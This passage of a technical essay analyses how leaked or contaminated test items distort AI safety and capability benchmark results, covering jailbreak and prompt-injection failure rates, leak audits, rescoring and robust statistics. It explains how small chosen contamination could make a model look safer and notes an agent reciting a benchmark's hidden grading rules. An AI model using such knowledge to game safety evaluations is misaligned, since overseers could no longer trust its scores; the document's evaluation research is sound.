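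Many adversarial tests score each item by the model's worst result across several attempts. OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in all of the attacker's attempts. Using 1,810 attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan, OpenAI estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts on a scenario succeeds at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. If only Astra's results are contaminated and ε is the share of contaminated scenarios, the claim that Astra is safer tolerates 18.5% chosen contamination or 69% random contamination. The tolerance for chosen contamination is much smaller if ε is the share of contaminated attempts. When only one of the 15 attempts would breach a scenario, making that attempt fail makes the scenario look safe, so altering 18.5%/15, or about 1.2% of attempts, could be enough to account for Astra's lead. This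 figure is rough because it assumes 15 attempts on every scenario and one success behind each hidden breach, but the difference is a reason to state whether ε refers to scenarios or attempts.

### Two versions with the same leak

Developers often compare a new version of a model with the previous one. Even if both trained on the same leaked items, the leak's effects on their scores may not cancel out.

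A claim that a new version fails less often than the old one holds under random contamination, at least for the direction of the change. If both versions pass every leaked item, contamination multiplies both observed failure rates by 1 − ε, where ε is the fraction of items leaked. An observed fall from 3% to 1% is then a cut of two-thirds at any ε, although with half the items leaked the real fall would be from 6% to 2%.

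Chosen contamination allows something worse. The old version might have passed all the leaked items without help, while the new one would have failed them all. The tolerance is then the difference between the observed rates, 2%, exactly as if only the new version had seen the leak. Sharing a leak helps only if the tester is willing to assume that the two versions would have done about equally well on the leaked items. Let d be the most by which the new version's clean failure rate on those items could exceed the old one's. The claim that the new version is safer then survives up to

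(q_old − q_new) / d

For a fall from 3% to 1%, this is 2% when d = 1 and 8% when d = 1/4. If d is below 2%, the claim survives any leak. Small values of d are plausible when a new version is a light update of the old one, but they are harder to defend after a change in safety training.

Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports safety only as changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro, without failure rates. The change on automated text safety is 0.10 percentage points, so the claim that the better-scoring version is safer has a tolerance of 0.10% under chosen contamination, or one item in a thousand. Google also describes the results as consistent with the older model's, a weaker claim that tolerates more contamination. If that means the new version is at most one percentage point less safe, the claim survives 0.9% contamination if the new version scored worse and 1.1% if it scored better.

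### Published figures

The table applies the formulas to results from three developers. The two Claude figures are the ones quoted at the start from Anthropic's Transparency Hub. The other results include OpenAI's failure rate for indirect prompt injection (instructions planted in material that the model reads). OpenAI separately reports that in its cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. The thresholds are round numbers chosen for illustration, and none of the developers made these exact claims. The tolerances are calculated from published rates, ignore sampling error, and are not evidence that any of the tests is contaminated.

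| Published result | Claim | Tolerance, chosen | Tolerance, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, election test: 0 failures in 300 | Below 2% | 2% | Any below 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, disordered eating: 4.36% | Below 5% | 0.64% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra, indirect prompt injection: 0.21% | Below 1% | 0.79% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan scenarios (1,810 attacks): 8.5% | Below 10% | 1.5% | 15% |
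| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, cyber jailbreaks: 8.5% and 41% | Astra is safer | 32.5% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Pro, text safety: 0.10 points apart | The better scorer is safer | 0.10% | Any below 100%, if both share the leak |

These are not all current models. Gemini 3.1 Pro is no longer Google's newest, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers Astra's successor.

A low failure rate does not guarantee a high tolerance. Opus 5.5's 4.36% and the Gray Swan 8.5% are both just below their thresholds, so they survive little contamination of either kind. With a 10% threshold, Opus 5.5's tolerances would be 5.64% and 56%.

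The prompt injection figure is the hardest to interpret. OpenAI tests Astra with attacks from GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and also uses that approach to train the model against prompt injection. If the claim is about GPT-Red's attacks, fresh ones would give much the same result, and the test may contain no contaminated items. If the claim is about attackers in general, the share of items whose results don't carry over could easily exceed 0.79%.

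OpenAI took a useful precaution with its fixed jailbreak sets by drawing half the prompts from an attacker that had produced none of the training data. Suppose the cyber figures come from a set like this and the held-out half is clean. Then ε is at most 50%, and the claim that Astra is safer than Sol survives if contamination is random (the limit is 79%) but not if it is chosen (the limit is 32.5%). If OpenAI reported the two halves separately, the held-out half could support the comparison by itself, without assuming that contamination is random.

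### Tolerances by claim

The summary below leaves out sampling error, and "100%" in it means any ε below 100%. For percentiles, q_s is the observed share of answers graded above s.

| Claim | Formula, chosen | Formula, random | Example | Tolerance, chosen | Tolerance, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate is below t | t − q | 1 − q/t | q = 0.1%, t = 1% | 0.9% | 90% |
| No failures found, so the rate is below t | t | 100% | t = 1% | 1% | 100% |
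| No failures found, so the model never fails | 0 | 100% | q = 0% | 0% | 100% |
| A is safer than B, only A contaminated | q_B − q_A | 1 − q_A/q_B | 1% and 3% | 2% | 67% |
| A is safer than B, and contamination can also add failures to B | (q_B − q_A)/2 | q_B − q_A | 1% and 3% | 1% | 2% |
| The α-quantile of harm is no higher than s | (1 − α) − q_s | 1 − q_s/(1 − α) | 99th percentile, q_s = 0.1% | 0.9% | 90% |
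| The α-quantile is below the top of the scale, with no answers at the top | 1 − α | 100% | 99th percentile | 1% | 100% |
| The worst score seen is the worst there is | 0 | 100% | Highest grade 9 out of 10 | 0% | 100% |
| The new version is safer, both share a leak | q_old − q_new | 100% | 3% to 1% | 2% | 100% |

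## Measuring the contaminated fraction and rescoring the test

Several kinds of audit estimate how much of a test has leaked by looking for items that the model saw in training. A tester can compare the share of such items, α, with a claim's contamination tolerance, but α is not quite the same as ε. A model may behave on an item it has seen as it would on a fresh one, in which case the item is exposed but not contaminated. A model may also improve on items it never saw, as Spiesberger and colleagues found. None of these audits can detect test recognition or wrong verdicts.

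### Text overlap, low loss and recitation

The most direct audit searches the training data for the test items. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of text, mostly from the web, and searched it for items from 24 benchmarks. They cut each item into overlapping strings of 50 characters. An item counts as "dirty" if at least 80% of its strings occur in the text, and as "suspicious" if between 20% and 80% do. In one large training collection, 27.7% of the sampled items from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, were dirty. The rates were much lower for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems (0% to 5.5%, depending on the collection), and for HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks (0% to 0.61%).

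This search finds only exact matches, so, like the filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried, it can miss paraphrases. An outsider also usually has to search public web crawls, because few developers publish their training data.

A tester who can see a model's token probabilities can look for unusually low loss instead. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss on a text is low if it gave the actual tokens high probabilities. Training lowers the loss on the training text. But some texts are easy to predict even for a model that has never seen them, so low loss on a single item is weak evidence that the model trained on it. These audits therefore pool many items.

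*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three such methods. LLM Dataset Inference compares loss-based scores on the suspect items with scores on similar items that the model can't have seen. When no unseen items exist, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses a small language model to write substitutes. CoDeC puts another item from the same benchmark before each item as an example. The example normally helps a model predict an unfamiliar kind of text, but it helps little or even hurts if the model has already trained on the benchmark. The CoDeC score is the share of items on which the example made the model less confident.

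One of their tests used four Pythia models, whose training data is public, and samples of 2,000 documents, about the size of the running benchmark. Each method gave 32 verdicts, half on text the models had trained on and half on held-out text. LLM Dataset Inference got 28 right and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference got 12. CoDeC got 16 right because it flagged every sample as training data. Across all their tests, on 25 models, 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. LLM Dataset Inference did worse when the comparison items differed in kind from the suspect ones, because that difference could produce a false sign of training.

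The third approach needs only the model's output. The tester gives the model the first part of an item and checks whether it can recite the rest. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) measured how often this test is wrong, using seven open models and 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME mathematics contests. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models. When the models saw the first 80% of a problem, they completed 8.6% of the problems exactly, although they had probably never seen most of them. Many AIME problems end in a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess. When the models saw only the first 40% or 60%, they completed none exactly.

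Recitation tests can also miss leaks. Earlier work cited by Anand found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, from the first 60% of their text. A reasoning model that DeepSeek built by training this one further completed only 2.6%. It may have kept the benefit of the leak but lost the ability to recite, although Anand does not claim to have proved this. A looser version of the test flagged Olmo 3 on 1 of 28 problems that appear in a public web collection, and on 16 of 163 that appear in neither that collection nor the training data of Olmo 3's predecessor. Anand advises treating a negative result as only weak evidence that nothing leaked.

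### How large a leak has to be before an audit finds it

A clean result can mean that the benchmark is clean or that the audit was too weak to notice a leak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, published a way to tell these apart in August 2026. Suppose an audit gives each item a score, such as its loss. Let P₀ be the distribution of scores on unseen items and P₁ the distribution on seen ones. If a fraction α of the benchmark is exposed, the scores come from the mixture

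Q = (1 − α)P₀ + αP₁

which has the same form as Huber's model. How easily an auditor can detect the exposed items depends on how different P₁ is from P₀. Shihab and colleagues measure this with ρ, defined by

ρ² = average over unseen items of ( P₁(y)/P₀(y) − 1 )²

where y is an item's score. If seen and unseen items produce the same scores, ρ is zero and no number of items will reveal a leak. In general, detection depends on the product αρ√m, where m is the number of items audited. When this product is close to zero, no test can do much better than its own false-alarm rate.

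Auditors can't usually calculate ρ, because it requires knowing both distributions in full. They can estimate a simpler quantity, the efficacy of their particular score:

e = |μ₁ − μ₀| / σ₀

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average scores on seen and unseen items, and σ₀ is the standard deviation on unseen items. Efficacy can never exceed ρ. An exposed fraction α moves the benchmark's average score by α(μ₁ − μ₀), and the sampling error of that average is σ₀/√m, so the shift is αe√m standard errors. An audit with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of finding a real leak needs a shift of 1.645 + 0.841 = 2.486 standard errors. The smallest fraction it can reliably detect is therefore about

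α = 2.486 / ( e√m )

With e = 0.5 and 400 items, that is 2.486/(0.5 × 20), or about 25%. The table gives other cases, calculated from the same formula.

| Efficacy e | 400 items | 2,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 22% | 9.9% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 11% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 12% | 5.6% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 4.1% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

An efficacy of 0.5 is realistic for some benchmarks. Shihab and colleagues measured efficacies of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 when they trained small models further on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, with four copies of each item. On Wikipedia text, they measured efficacies as high as 4.6.

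Many of the tolerances for chosen contamination in the previous section were around 1% or lower. With e = 0.5, finding a 0.9% leak would take about 305,000 items. On the running benchmark, an audit with e = 0.5 would raise an alarm over the 2% leak about 12% of the time, compared with 5% of the time if there were no leak. A cleverer test would not help much. Shihab and colleagues prove that at a 5% false-alarm rate no test can find a leak with a probability above

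5% + ½√( (1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1 )

which is 28.5% for the running benchmark if ρ is also 0.5.

An audit is more useful if contamination is random. With q = 0.1%, the claim "below 1%" tolerates 90% random contamination, so a clean result from a 400-item audit is good support for the claim as long as the leak was random, even though the audit can detect only leaks of 25% or more.

These figures assume the auditor knows the average score on unseen items exactly, but in practice the auditor has to estimate it from a sample. With n₀ unseen items for comparison, m in the formula becomes 1/(1/m + 1/n₀). For 400 benchmark items and 250 unseen ones, this raises the smallest detectable fraction from 25% to 40%. An outside auditor of a closed model generally has neither a matched unseen set nor a set of items known to have been in training, so they can't estimate e at all.

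How well leaked items can be detected also depends on the form in which they leaked. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on 200 SQuAD items in several forms and compared the results with matched runs that left the items out. Exact copies shifted the loss by 1.01 standard deviations, paraphrases by 0.70, and versions with shuffled words by 0.44. Training on the answers alone had no measurable effect. The paraphrase runs used only 138 of the 200 items, so the comparison is rough. Still, the paraphrase result is encouraging because text searches tend to miss paraphrases.

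### Where the theory failed its own tests

Shihab and colleagues used the formula in reverse to calculate how many items an audit would need to have an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a 20% leak. They then ran audits of that size in nine trials that had passed their validity checks. They report that all nine fell short, with power between 1% and 74%. In a typical trial, the audit needed about 1.7 times as many items as the formula gave. They suspect that the normal approximation breaks down at such small sizes (14 to 72 items), but they did not isolate the cause. The approximation should be better at 400 items or more, but it would be safer to treat the percentages in the table above as optimistic.

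Simulating the actual test on calibration data worked better than the formula. In eight of the nine trials, the simulation gave audit sizes with power between 79% and 92%. In the ninth, it gave no size because the simulated power never reached the target. The formula had recommended 22 items for that trial, which gave a power of 1%.

Six earlier trials had a more basic problem, because their seen and unseen texts came from different collections. A classifier given only the text could tell them apart with an AUROC of about 0.95, so any difference in loss might have come from the texts rather than from training. Young's comparison of published and new prompts has the same weakness.

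Their most ambitious tool was a guaranteed lower limit on α. It takes the average audit score, between 0 and 1, for the benchmark, for known unseen items and for known seen items:

lower limit = ( benchmark − unseen − allowance ) / ( seen − unseen + allowance )

Each allowance covers the sampling error in the averages. The limit is valid for any distribution of scores, but it is useless at ordinary sample sizes. With 512 benchmark items and 250 unseen ones, the allowance in the numerator is about 0.17. The measured difference between seen and unseen items was only 0.11 to 0.26, so even at the top of that range, about 64% of the benchmark would have to be exposed before the limit typically rose above zero. It did not rise above zero in any of the trials. A positive limit would be trustworthy, but a limit of zero is no evidence that a benchmark is clean. Certifying a leak of 10% to 20% would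 take between 3,500 and 79,000 items in each group.

They also did not test any of this on modern models. Their largest had 1.4 billion parameters.

### Four base models and 20 benchmarks

Recitation can give much stronger evidence when the prompt contains no part of the leaked item. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), from GAIR and Xinxu AI, tested four base models this way. Base models have been pre-trained on large amounts of text but not yet taught to hold a conversation or refuse requests. The 20 benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, science and code. They measure capability, not safety, so a high score is good and a leak makes the model look more able.

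The team gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write out other items from the same test. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered one HumanEval problem and then wrote out the next four in order, with the official solutions and a spelling mistake from the original. None of those four problems was in the prompt, so the model couldn't have worked them out from their opening text, whereas in Anand's tests a model could have completed an item that way.

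The team counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any answer options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer, all together. They ignored differences in capitals and spacing but accepted no paraphrases or equivalent answers. For GSM8K, the question and the final number had to match. The table shows six of the benchmarks, and the averages over all 20 before and after the team marked every leaked item as wrong.

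| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| HumanEval+, leaked | 2.4% | 2.4% | 7.9% | 6.1% |
| OpenBookQA, leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K, leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main, leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU, leaked | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| Average score, all items | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
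| Average score, leaked items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. According to Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), the released model is the checkpoint from the end of pre-training, so the items must have been in the pre-training data. They probably did not come from ordinary web pages, since Xu and colleagues found almost no HumanEval items in web crawls. A model that recites items in their original order more likely trained on a copy of the test file.

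One benchmark, WinoGrande, produced matches without a leak because its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers. A model that sees one sentence can work out the other. All four models "recited" between 12.6% and 14.4% of the benchmark, but the team does not treat these matches as evidence of a leak.

The team also repeated two studies of finished agents. In the first, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated grading rules that appeared only in a coding benchmark's hidden tests. An automated judge counted this on 9 of 63 tasks while the agent was solving them and on 34 of 66 when it was asked to list its instructions, compared with 1 and 6 tasks for its predecessor. In the second, two agents scored 13 and 16 points lower after small changes to familiar coding tasks. The agents may have over-practised on the originals, or the changes may have made the tasks harder.

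### What to do with the leaked items

Once an audit has identified the leaked items, a tester can leave them out or mark them as wrong. The results can be very different. GSM8K has 1,319 items, and ERNIE originally scored 91.21%, which is 1,203 correct answers. About 80.1% of the items leaked, which leaves about 262 that the model did not recite. After the team marked the leaked items as wrong, the score was 17.21%, or 227 correct answers, all of them on those 262 items. Excluding the leaked items therefore gives

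17.21 / ( 100 − 80.1 ) = 86.5%

The worst-case range covers every result the model might have had on the leaked items without the leak. The clean score is 17.21% if it would have failed them all and 17.21 + 80.1 = 97.31% if it would have solved them all. The worst-case range for missing survey answers is calculated the same way.

Each of these numbers depends on a different assumption. The original 91.21% is right if the model would have got the same number of leaked items right without the leak. The 86.5% is based on the assumption that the leaked items are as hard on average as the others. The 17.21% is the true clean score only if the model could not have solved any of the leaked items without help. The range from 17% to 97% needs no assumption about the leaked items, but like the 86.5% and 17.21% figures, it relies on the other 262 items being clean.

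The score of 17.21% isn't a believable estimate of ability. The other three models, which recited few GSM8K items, scored between 72% and 85%. Even a model that could solve every GSM8K problem unaided would score only 19.9% under this rule if it had seen the same 80.1% of the items. The team calls the score conservative, and it is best read as a lower limit.

The 86.5% figure is more plausible, and it suggests that the leak did much less damage than its size implies. ERNIE got 92.4% of the leaked items right, about six points above its score on the other items. It missed about 80 problems whose questions and final answers it had written out in the other run. But the leaked items may have been easier or harder to begin with, so the six-point gap may overstate or understate the leak's effect.

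The table repeats the calculation for other benchmarks, using the published scores for ERNIE.

| Benchmark | Leaked | Original score | Leaked items marked wrong | Leaked items excluded | Worst-case range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% | 4% to 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97.3% | 14% to 99.6% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86.5% | 17% to 97% |
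| GPQA-Main | 34.6% | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50.2% | 33% to 67% |
| MMLU | 6.9% | 86.9% | 80.6% | 86.5% | 81% to 87% |

Exclusion makes the biggest difference on GPQA-Main, a set of graduate-level science questions. ERNIE answered 76% of the leaked questions correctly and 50% of the rest, which is about the same as the other three models' scores of 47.5% to 50.9%. Those models recited no GPQA-Main items, so their results could help test the assumption about difficulty. If they do equally well on the questions ERNIE recited and the ones it did not, exclusion is probably fair.

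Excluding items also throws away data. Only six HumanEval items remain. ERNIE solved all six, but the 95% Wilson interval for its score runs from 61% to 100%. For GSM8K the interval is 82% to 90%.

ERNIE's fall to last place depends on the rule. If we exclude the leaked items from each benchmark instead, its average over the 20 benchmarks is about 84.2, and it stays first because the other three models' averages hardly change. The leak is real under both rules, but the data don't establish that ERNIE is the weakest of the four.

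Counting every leaked item as a failure on a refusal test is equivalent to marking leaked items as wrong. Suppose an audit of the benchmark in the running example had identified all 40 leaked requests. Excluding them gives a failure rate of 20/1,960, or 1.02%, and counting them as failures gives 60/2,000, or 3%. Counting them as failures is exactly right here because the model used to fail all 40. On GSM8K, marking every leaked item as wrong is almost certainly far off. In both cases, an audit can identify the leaked items but not how the model would have done on them without the leak.

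### Leaks that the audit missed

All of the rescored figures count an item as clean if the model did not recite it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* warns that finding no matches does not establish that an item is clean, and its own results show how much an audit can miss. HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval with more thorough tests. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% counted as leaked, because the strict rule also requires the reference solution to match and the two benchmarks can have different reference solutions. Marking the leaked items as wrong lowers ERNIE's HumanEval+ score from 84.8% to 78.7% under the strict rule and to 1.2% if a matching question is enough.

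The difference between the leak rates on GPQA-Main and MMLU may also come partly from output length. The team let the models write up to 4,096 tokens on GPQA-Main but only 256 on MMLU, which leaves room for far fewer recited items per run.

Undetected leaks distort the exclusion figures most, because they make up a larger share of the items that remain. Suppose the audit missed leaks in another 5% of GSM8K. That is 66 of the 1,319 items, but a quarter of the 262 left after exclusion. If the model got all 66 right only because of the leak, its clean score on the 262 items would be about 61% instead of 86.5%. The bottom of the worst-case range would fall from 17% to 12%, so 17%, the score with known leaked items marked wrong, would no longer be a safe lower limit. The top would stay at 97% as long as a leak never turns a right answer into a wrong one.

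OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, may be a case of this. If a matching question alone counts as a leak, 55 of its 500 items remain, and ERNIE got all 55 right. DeepSeek's model scored 95.8% on the whole benchmark, and a model with that success rate would get 55 out of 55 about 9% of the time. ERNIE may be good at these questions, or its training data may have included the remaining ones in a form that it did not reproduce.

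## What medians, trimming and batching do to safety scores

When an audit misses some leaks, the test still contains unidentified contaminated items. Robust statistics has standard estimators for such data. The median does not depend on how far extreme values lie from the middle, the trimmed mean discards them, and the Huber estimator gives them less weight. All three limit the influence of values far from the rest, which on a safety test are usually the failures.

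### Pass–fail verdicts

The median of a set of verdicts is 0 whenever fewer than half the items fail, so it is 0 for the running benchmark and would still be 0 with 900 failures.

The trimmed mean discards a share a of the lowest values and the same share of the highest, then averages what is left. With verdicts, the lowest values are passes and the highest are failures. As long as a is no larger than q, the failures that remain make up a share q − a of the original items, so the trimmed mean is

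(q − a) / (1 − 2a)

It reaches zero when a equals q, because by then trimming has deleted every failure.

| Share trimmed from each end | Trimmed mean, q = 1% | Trimmed mean, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 0.51% | 9.60% |
| 1% | 0% | 9.18% |
| 5% | 0% | 5.56% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the running example, the leak turned 40 failures into false passes. Trimming 1% from each end removes all 20 remaining genuine failures, which are the reliable evidence of danger. It also removes 20 of the 1,980 passes, but on average fewer than one of those 20 is a false pass, so nearly all the false passes still count toward the score.

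Trimming one end at a time is more useful than trimming both. Dropping failures that make up a share ε of all items lowers the failure rate from q to (q − ε)/(1 − ε), and dropping the same number of passes instead raises it to q/(1 − ε). These are Horowitz and Manski's bounds for random contamination. For verdicts, one-sided trimming therefore gives the two ends of the range, while trimming both ends gives a single number inside it that there is no particular reason to prefer.

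The Huber estimator can also be written as a minimisation. *LARP* (2025), a paper on cleaning data before several learners use it, defines it as the value that minimises a total penalty. The penalty on each data point grows with the square of its distance up to a cut-off δ, and only in proportion to the distance after that. A very small δ gives the median and a very large one gives the mean. For verdicts with q below one half and δ below 1 − q, the minimum works out at

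δ × q / (1 − q)

With q = 1%, the estimate is 0.10% for δ = 0.1, 0.51% for δ = 0.5 and 1% for δ = 0.99. A tester could get any figure between zero and the observed rate by changing δ, and the verdicts give no basis for choosing it. The version described at the start avoids this problem only because it uses the ordinary average when the estimated spread is zero.

Welz (2024), in *Robust Estimation and Inference with Categorical Data*, explains why better tuning would not help. Classical methods identify outliers by their size, order or distance from a centre, which categories need not have. Welz therefore develops estimators that compare how often each outcome occurs with how often a model predicts it, and limit the influence of large mismatches. This works for questionnaires, where a model predicts the frequency of many response patterns and careless respondents produce patterns that should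 be very rare under the model. With a single failure rate, there is never a mismatch to limit, because if 1% of items fail, a predicted rate of 1% fits perfectly. Every estimator in Welz's class therefore returns the observed rate.

### Graded scores

Grades and times do have distances, and here the classical estimators do what they were designed for. The Huber estimator in *Evidence-grounded large language models guide perovskite solar cell design and optimization* gives a score s the weight

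min( 1, 1.345 σ̂ / |s − μ| )

where μ is the current estimate and σ̂ is the median distance from the median, divided by 0.6745 so that it matches the standard deviation of normally distributed data. For the five testers' times used earlier (11, 12, 14, 15 and 18 minutes), the median distance from the median is 2 and σ̂ is about 2.97, so any time within 3.99 minutes of the estimate gets full weight. The procedure settles at 14.0. It still does so if the 18 becomes 1,800, because the weight of that entry drops to about 0.002.

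Huber worked out which cut-off gives the smallest worst-case variance for each contamination rate ε, as *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* (2015) recounts. By his formula, the constant 1.345 is best when ε is about 6%. But he assumed that errors fall symmetrically around the true value. Leaks mostly push scores in one direction, so bias is the bigger concern. Huber's 1964 paper showed that the median limits bias best among estimators that shift along with the data, according to Adrover and Ruiz's *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025).

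The median's worst bias under random contamination is easy to derive. Suppose clean scores are normal with standard deviation σ and every contaminated score lies far above them. Half of all the scores lie below the observed median, and all of that half are clean. If the median has moved up by b, then

(1 − ε) Φ( b/σ ) = 1/2, so b = σ Φ⁻¹( 1 / (2(1 − ε)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If an adversary can instead pick which scores to replace, it does most damage by turning the lowest ones into very high ones, and the bias becomes σΦ⁻¹(1/2 + ε).

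The table adds an invented example in which a judge grades the harm in each answer from 0 to 10. Clean grades are roughly normal, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The last three columns show shifts in grades under random contamination.

| ε | Median's worst bias, random | Median's worst bias, chosen | Median, either way | Mean, if contaminated answers all get 0 | Mean, if they all get 10 |
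|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14σ | 0.25σ | 0.21 | −0.30 | +0.70 |
| 25% | 0.43σ | 0.67σ | 0.65 | −0.75 | +1.75 |
| 40% | 0.97σ | 1.28σ | 1.45 | −1.20 | +2.80 |

Whether contamination is random or deliberately chosen matters far less for the median than it did for low failure rates. Many scores lie close to the median, so removing a few from one side does not move it much.

How much the median improves on the mean depends on the direction of the error. The median is much better against false alarms, because the scale extends seven grades above the mean. It is only slightly better against contamination that hides harm, and worse at ε = 40%, because hiding harm can lower a score by only three grades on average. Safe models have low grades, so scores on a safety test usually have more room to rise than to fall.

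Some judges grade each answer on several scales, such as how specific it is and how dangerous. The Tukey median, the usual extension of the median to several dimensions, tolerates less contamination than the median on a single scale. Adrover and Ruiz put its breakdown point at one third, and their formula for normal data gives a worst bias of 0.28σ at ε = 10%, twice the figure for a single scale.

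The perovskite study reported the Huber score and the ordinary mean separately, and safety testers could do the same. If the two differ noticeably, a minority of answers caused the difference, and the testers can find and read them.

### When whole batches go wrong

A tester can turn pass–fail results into graded scores by grouping them, because the failure rate of a batch of 400 verdicts can take 401 values. Suppose a tester runs 100 sessions, each with 400 fresh requests from the same pool, and the true failure rate is 10%, but the results of 10 sessions are recorded wrongly. If a logging fault records every answer in those 10 sessions as safe, the average over all 100 falls by 1 percentage point, to 9%. If a faulty judge instead marks every answer in them as harmful, the average rises by 9 percentage points, to 19%.

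The median session barely moves. The failure rates of the good sessions have a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9/400), or 1.5 points. By the formula above, replacing a tenth of the sessions can shift the median by at most about 0.14 × 1.5 = 0.21 points. Failures come in whole numbers, so in practice the median session goes from 40 failures to 39 or 41. (With only 100 sessions, the median also has a sampling error of about 0.19 points.)

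Qiao and Valiant showed in 2017 how far this idea can go. Let k now stand for the number of items in a batch, ε for the share of batches that are contaminated, and η for the most by which the clean batches' true failure rates may differ from the rate the tester wants to know. Given enough batches, their method has an error of order

η + ε/√k

When the clean batches are all alike, η is zero and the error shrinks as batches grow, even though the contaminated share stays the same. In the example, making batches four times as large would halve the median's worst-case bias.

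*Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (Kamath, Majid and colleagues, 2026) explains why batching helps. An adversary that can alter single items can make a failure rate of 10% look like 9% by changing one item in a hundred. If it has to replace whole batches, it must also reproduce the pattern of results across batches. Batches of 400 requests with failure rates of 10% and 9% are much easier to tell apart than single verdicts at those rates, so the adversary has to replace a larger share of batches to disguise one rate as the other. A batch with no failures would be easy to spot, and batches that resemble the rest can't shift the average far.

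There is a matching limit. As Jain and Orlitsky (2020), in *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches*, restate it, no method can guarantee an error below

η + ε / ( 2√(2k) )

even with unlimited batches. For ε = 10%, k = 400 and identical clean batches, that is 0.18 points. Qiao and Valiant's proof uses failure rates near 50%, where the median's worst bias would be 0.35 points, so a method as simple as the median comes within a factor of two of the limit.

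### Guarantees at realistic sizes

These theorems describe how errors scale, but their constants are too large for the bounds to be very useful on a real benchmark. For a single rate, Qiao and Valiant prove an error of at most 3η + 60ε/√k when ε is below 1/900. With η = 0 and 400 items per batch, this bound is 3ε, whereas contamination can never shift the plain average by more than ε. The bound falls below ε only when batches have more than 3,600 items.

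*Improved Robust Estimation for Erdős-Rényi Graphs* (2025), a paper on random networks, proves a similar result for the median itself. If d is the expected number of failures per batch, the error in the median count is at most on the order of ε√d, even when an adversary inspects the batches before replacing some of them. In the example, ε√d is 0.63 failures, close to the shift of one failure found above. But the proof assumes at least 10,000 expected failures per batch, contamination of at most 1%, and at least ten billion batches.

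*Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) made the approach more practical. Its theorem covers contamination of up to 40% of batches, and in simulations with up to 49% its method did nearly as well as one given a list of the bad batches. In the paper's three-batch example, where one batch may be bad, the estimate is the average of the two that agree best. With 38, 43 and 0 failures in batches of 400, the two closest give 10.1%, while the average of all three is 6.75%. An adversary could raise the estimate to 11.25% by supplying 47 failures instead of 0, because 43 is closer to 47 than to 38.

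For larger collections they score each batch by the square of its distance from the median batch, count the score as zero if the distance is below a threshold, and delete batches at random in proportion to their scores until the total is small. The threshold is

3 √( ln(6e/ε) / k )

where e is 2.718. At ε = 10% and k = 400, it is 34 percentage points. A session that wrongly shows no failures is only 10 points below the median, so it scores zero and stays in. A batch would need about 4,600 items before the rule noticed such a session. A tester could choose a tighter threshold, but would then be working outside the theorem.

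Later work has mostly made the methods faster. Kamath and colleagues give a method that runs in reasonable time and comes within a factor of √(log(1/ε)) of the best possible rate. They also give evidence that no fast method in a broad class can avoid that factor. Speed matters for data with thousands of possible outcomes, such as words typed on phones. It was not a problem for failure rates, because a verdict has only two outcomes.

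All these results require contamination to be confined to some of the batches. A tester can also split any benchmark into random blocks, average each block and take the median of the averages, the method studied in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017). On the running benchmark, five random blocks of 400 would each contain about eight of the 40 hidden failures and four of the 20 visible ones, so the median block would report about 1%, the same as the plain average. To guarantee that most blocks are free of contamination, the tester would need more than 80 of them. With 100 blocks of 20 items, even a clean model that fails 3% of requests has no failures in 54% of its blocks, so the median is again zero.

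### A model that fails in a tenth of categories

The sessions in the example all drew on one pool of requests, but benchmark batches more often differ by design, with separate categories for weapons, fraud and self-harm. Suppose a test has 100 categories of 400 requests each, and the model fails 91% of the requests in each of ten categories and 1% in each of the other 90. No item is contaminated, and the overall failure rate is 0.1 × 91% + 0.9 × 1% = 10%.

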